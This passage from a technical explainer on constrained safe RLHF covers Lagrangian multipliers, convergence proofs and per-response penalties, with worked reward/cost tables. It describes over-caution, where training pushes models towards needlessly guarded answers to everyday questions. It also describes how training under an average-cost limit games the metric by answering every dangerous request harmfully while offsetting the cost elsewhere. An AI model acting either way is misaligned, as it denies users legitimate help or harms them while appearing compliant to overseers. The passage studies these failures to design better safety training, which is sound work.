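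π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is only one best policy. If two different policies tied, a policy with their averaged response probabilities would have the same average R − λC and a smaller penalty, so it would beat both.

In the two-action example, suppose the starting model takes the risky action half the time and β is 0.1. The penalty then has the same effect as the earlier entropy bonus, and the optimal 20% policy is the best response at one value of the multiplier.

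Training therefore means finding the right multiplier. The program can average the multipliers from all rounds and put the result into the formula, which gives one policy instead of a mixture. If the average is close to the right multiplier, the policy's cost is close to the limit. How close depends on β. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected cost falls as the multiplier rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. At the solution of the two-action example, the rate is 0.16/0.1 = 1.6, so an error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes the cost by about 0.016. With β = 0.001, the same error would move the cost to almost 0 or almost 1, much as if there were no penalty.

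*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) builds a training method on this formula. The method uses a fixed record of comparisons judged by a main population and by a protected group. It aims to maximise the main population's average reward while keeping the protected group's average reward above a minimum. It estimates both rewards, substitutes them into the formula and searches only for the multiplier. A cautious version allows for estimation error and returns a single policy, rather than a mixture, that meets the true minimum with high probability.

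The proof assumes a known, finite set of prompts, rewards that are linear in known features, and a starting model that gives every response some probability. It also assumes that the program can calculate averages under π_λ exactly, which Latham and Moharrami call a substantial assumption for open-ended text. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

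Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues avoid this sum by sampling. They draw several responses from the starting model for each of a small set of prompts and use these samples to estimate the multiplier. They leave the model's parameters unchanged, so there is no training that could oscillate. In use, the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC. But choosing the best of N differs from drawing from π_λ. With N = 1, for example, the system returns the starting model's response regardless of the multiplier. The developer therefore still has to measure the average cost of the system as used.

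### Convergence of the last checkpoint

For an ordinary neural network, the program can only move towards π_λ in small steps, and the swings described in the previous section can return. Li, Ju and Shroff damp them with optimistic updates. They prove that, if the policy can take any response probabilities, the combined distance of the policy and the multipliers from the solution is at most a constant times ρᵗ after t rounds, with ρ below 1. The proof requires bounded scores, a policy that meets every limit by some margin, and a starting model that gives every response at least some minimum positive probability.

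For neural networks, the proof establishes convergence only to a region around the solution. Errors in each update accumulate to at most 2/(1 − ρ) times a term that depends on their size, and this factor is 200 when ρ is 0.99.

They illustrate the method with two actions, a limit of 0.3 on the probability of the risky one, β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. With steps this large, the optimistic method settles and the ordinary one does not. Near the solution, the ordinary method is stable if the multiplier's step size times 0.3 × 0.7 is less than β, so it would also have settled with a step size below about 0.24.

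Their language-model experiment also used large steps on purpose. They trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version ended within the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. Only the multiplier's update was optimistic, and the language model learned with a standard method, so the experiment did not directly test the theorem's algorithm. The result shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but not how often that happens at normal settings.

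### Keeping every checkpoint within the limit

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often an ordinary Lagrangian method violates safety constraints during training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 rounds and estimated that 43.5% of the policies produced during training violated the harmlessness constraint. In a smaller artificial task with three constraints, the share was 66.6% with little noise in the feedback and 68.9% with more.

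This is direct evidence that the alternation occurs in language models as well as in robots and worked examples. It doesn't show how often Safe RLHF fails in normal use, though, because the researchers froze the model and trained only eight added parameters, using a different learning algorithm.

Their own method keeps every policy within the limits. It adds to the reward a small multiple of ln(margin) for each constraint, where the margin is the distance to the limit. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which steers the policy away from the limit. The method also limits each step so that no constraint loses more than half its margin. It chooses the direction of each step by making small random changes to the parameters and having people compare the new responses with the old ones. Because people read the responses from these randomly changed policies, the guarantee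 covers those policies too.

The theorem requires a starting policy known to meet every limit by some margin. It also assumes that whenever a policy is close to several limits, some small change moves it away from all of them at once. Under these and some technical assumptions, all the policies used in training are safe with high probability.

None of the method's policies broke the limit in the language-model test. Average helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the ordinary method. The ordinary method's safe policies alone averaged 2.86, so the added caution reduced helpfulness.

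The need for human judgements is a bigger obstacle. The paper's settings imply that the 300 rounds used about 157 million yes-or-no judgements, all simulated from reward and cost models. In theory, the number of judgements needed grows as the sum of two terms, 1/ε⁸ and d⁵/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted error and d is now the number of trained parameters. The first term, which the paper stresses does not depend on d, dominates only when ε is below 1/d⁵, ignoring constants, or about 0.00003 for eight parameters. At larger errors the second term dominates, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of judgements by about 32.

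### Harm on some prompts, caution on others

Every limit discussed so far in this section applies to an average over prompts. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses. A policy that stays within its limit throughout training has no guarantee at that level either.

Suppose that half of all prompts are everyday questions and half are dangerous requests. For each type, the model can respond in two ways:

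| Prompt and response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday question, full answer | 3 | −1 |
| Everyday question, guarded answer | 2 | −7 |
| Dangerous request, refusal | 0 | −1 |
| Dangerous request, harmful answer | 4 | +5 |

A model that answers everyday questions fully and refuses dangerous requests has an average cost of −1 and an average reward of 1.5. A model that gives guarded answers to every everyday question and harmful answers to every dangerous request has the same average cost but an average reward of 3. If the limit on average cost is zero, the policy with the highest average reward gives harmful answers to all dangerous requests and guarded answers to two-thirds of everyday questions, for a reward of about 3.17.

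The multiplier produces this result because it applies the same penalty per unit of cost on every prompt. A guarded answer gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid 6 units of cost, while a harmful answer gains 4 units of reward and adds 6 units of cost. Training therefore favours guarded answers on prompts where caution loses little reward, and harmful answers on prompts where harm gains more. Last-iterate convergence doesn't help, because training converges to this policy.

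Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training it further under a limit on average cost did not make it safer.

### Penalising each harmful response

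Peng and colleagues take the positive part of each response's cost before averaging. The learner maximises the average of R(x, y) − λ[C(x, y)]+, minus the KL penalty. In the example, guarded answers to everyday questions no longer earn credit. Once λ exceeds 0.8, a harmful answer also scores less than a refusal, so the best policy answers everyday questions fully and refuses all dangerous requests.

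In their program, safe responses are trained only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty for harm. The weight λ never falls, but the program caps it. The table compares the results with those of Safe RLHF, using the same cost model for both:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
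| Alpaca-7B | Penalty on each response | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Penalty on each response | −12.43 | 91.46% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The new method also gave both models higher average helpfulness scores than Safe RLHF did, which fits the idea that the average limit had encouraged needless caution. This explanation is an inference, because the scores do not count cautious answers. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had released, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

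A typical language model gives every possible response a positive probability, so a finite penalty can make harmful responses rare but not impossible.

Penalising individual responses also makes errors in the cost model matter more. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that this would require a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated it unsafe, with a score of 0.80, apparently because of certain keywords. Under an average limit, other responses could offset this error, but a penalty on each response would directly discourage the harmless answer.

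### Other ways to tighten the constraint

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a positive part, but takes it after averaging over prompts and responses. The paper says that this enforces safety in expectation but not for each sample. In the two-category example, the policy that gives harmful answers to all dangerous requests has an average cost of zero, so it incurs no penalty.

The paper's cost model limits how far low scores can offset high ones in the average, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. If the average is at most 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 20% of responses can score 0.5 or more, a bound that would not hold if scores could be negative.

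*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the average cost. Its method trains a model against a stricter limit, then tests it on held-out prompts. If an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is too high, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model. This protects against releasing a model whose average cost is too high, but low costs on some prompts can still offset high costs on others. Training against the stricter limit can also add caution in the wrong place. In the example, a 95% confidence bound based on 1,000 responses raises the share of guarded answers to everyday questions from 67% to about 76%, while every dangerous request still gets a harmful answer.

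Their cost model also learns only from comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues use. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding a constant to all scores for one prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine which responses have a cost below zero, so a threshold means little until someone calibrates the scores.

According to Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, a method called RAD replaces the limit on average harm with a dominance constraint, which applies to the whole distribution of harm. In the simplest form of dominance, the share of responses above each harm level must be no larger than under a reference model. The trained model then cannot offset more harmful answers with extra caution on everyday questions. But harm can still shift between prompts, because the constraint counts harmful responses regardless of which prompts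 produce them, and if the reference model is harmful, the trained model can be just as harmful.

The next table shows the best policy for the two-category example under each rule, without the KL penalty. The dominance rule uses a reference model that answers all everyday questions fully and gives harmful answers to a quarter of dangerous requests.

| Rule | Guarded answers to everyday questions | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Average reward |
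|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most zero | 67% | 100% | 3.17 |
| Large penalty on the positive part of the average | 67% | 100% | 3.17 |
| High-confidence bound on the average | 76% | 100% | 3.12 |
| Dominance over the reference model | 0% | 25% | 2.00 |
| Large penalty on each harmful response | 0% | 0% | 1.50 |

These figures follow from the definitions. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues, whose method appears in the table, directly compare an average limit with a penalty on each response.

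A developer could also have the held-out test count unsafe responses for each type of prompt instead of measuring the average cost. By the same calculation as for randomly sampled policies, 299 safe responses to 299 dangerous requests would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses to dangerous requests are unsafe, provided that users send requests similar to those in the test. The model that gives harmful answers to every dangerous request would fail this test on the first request.
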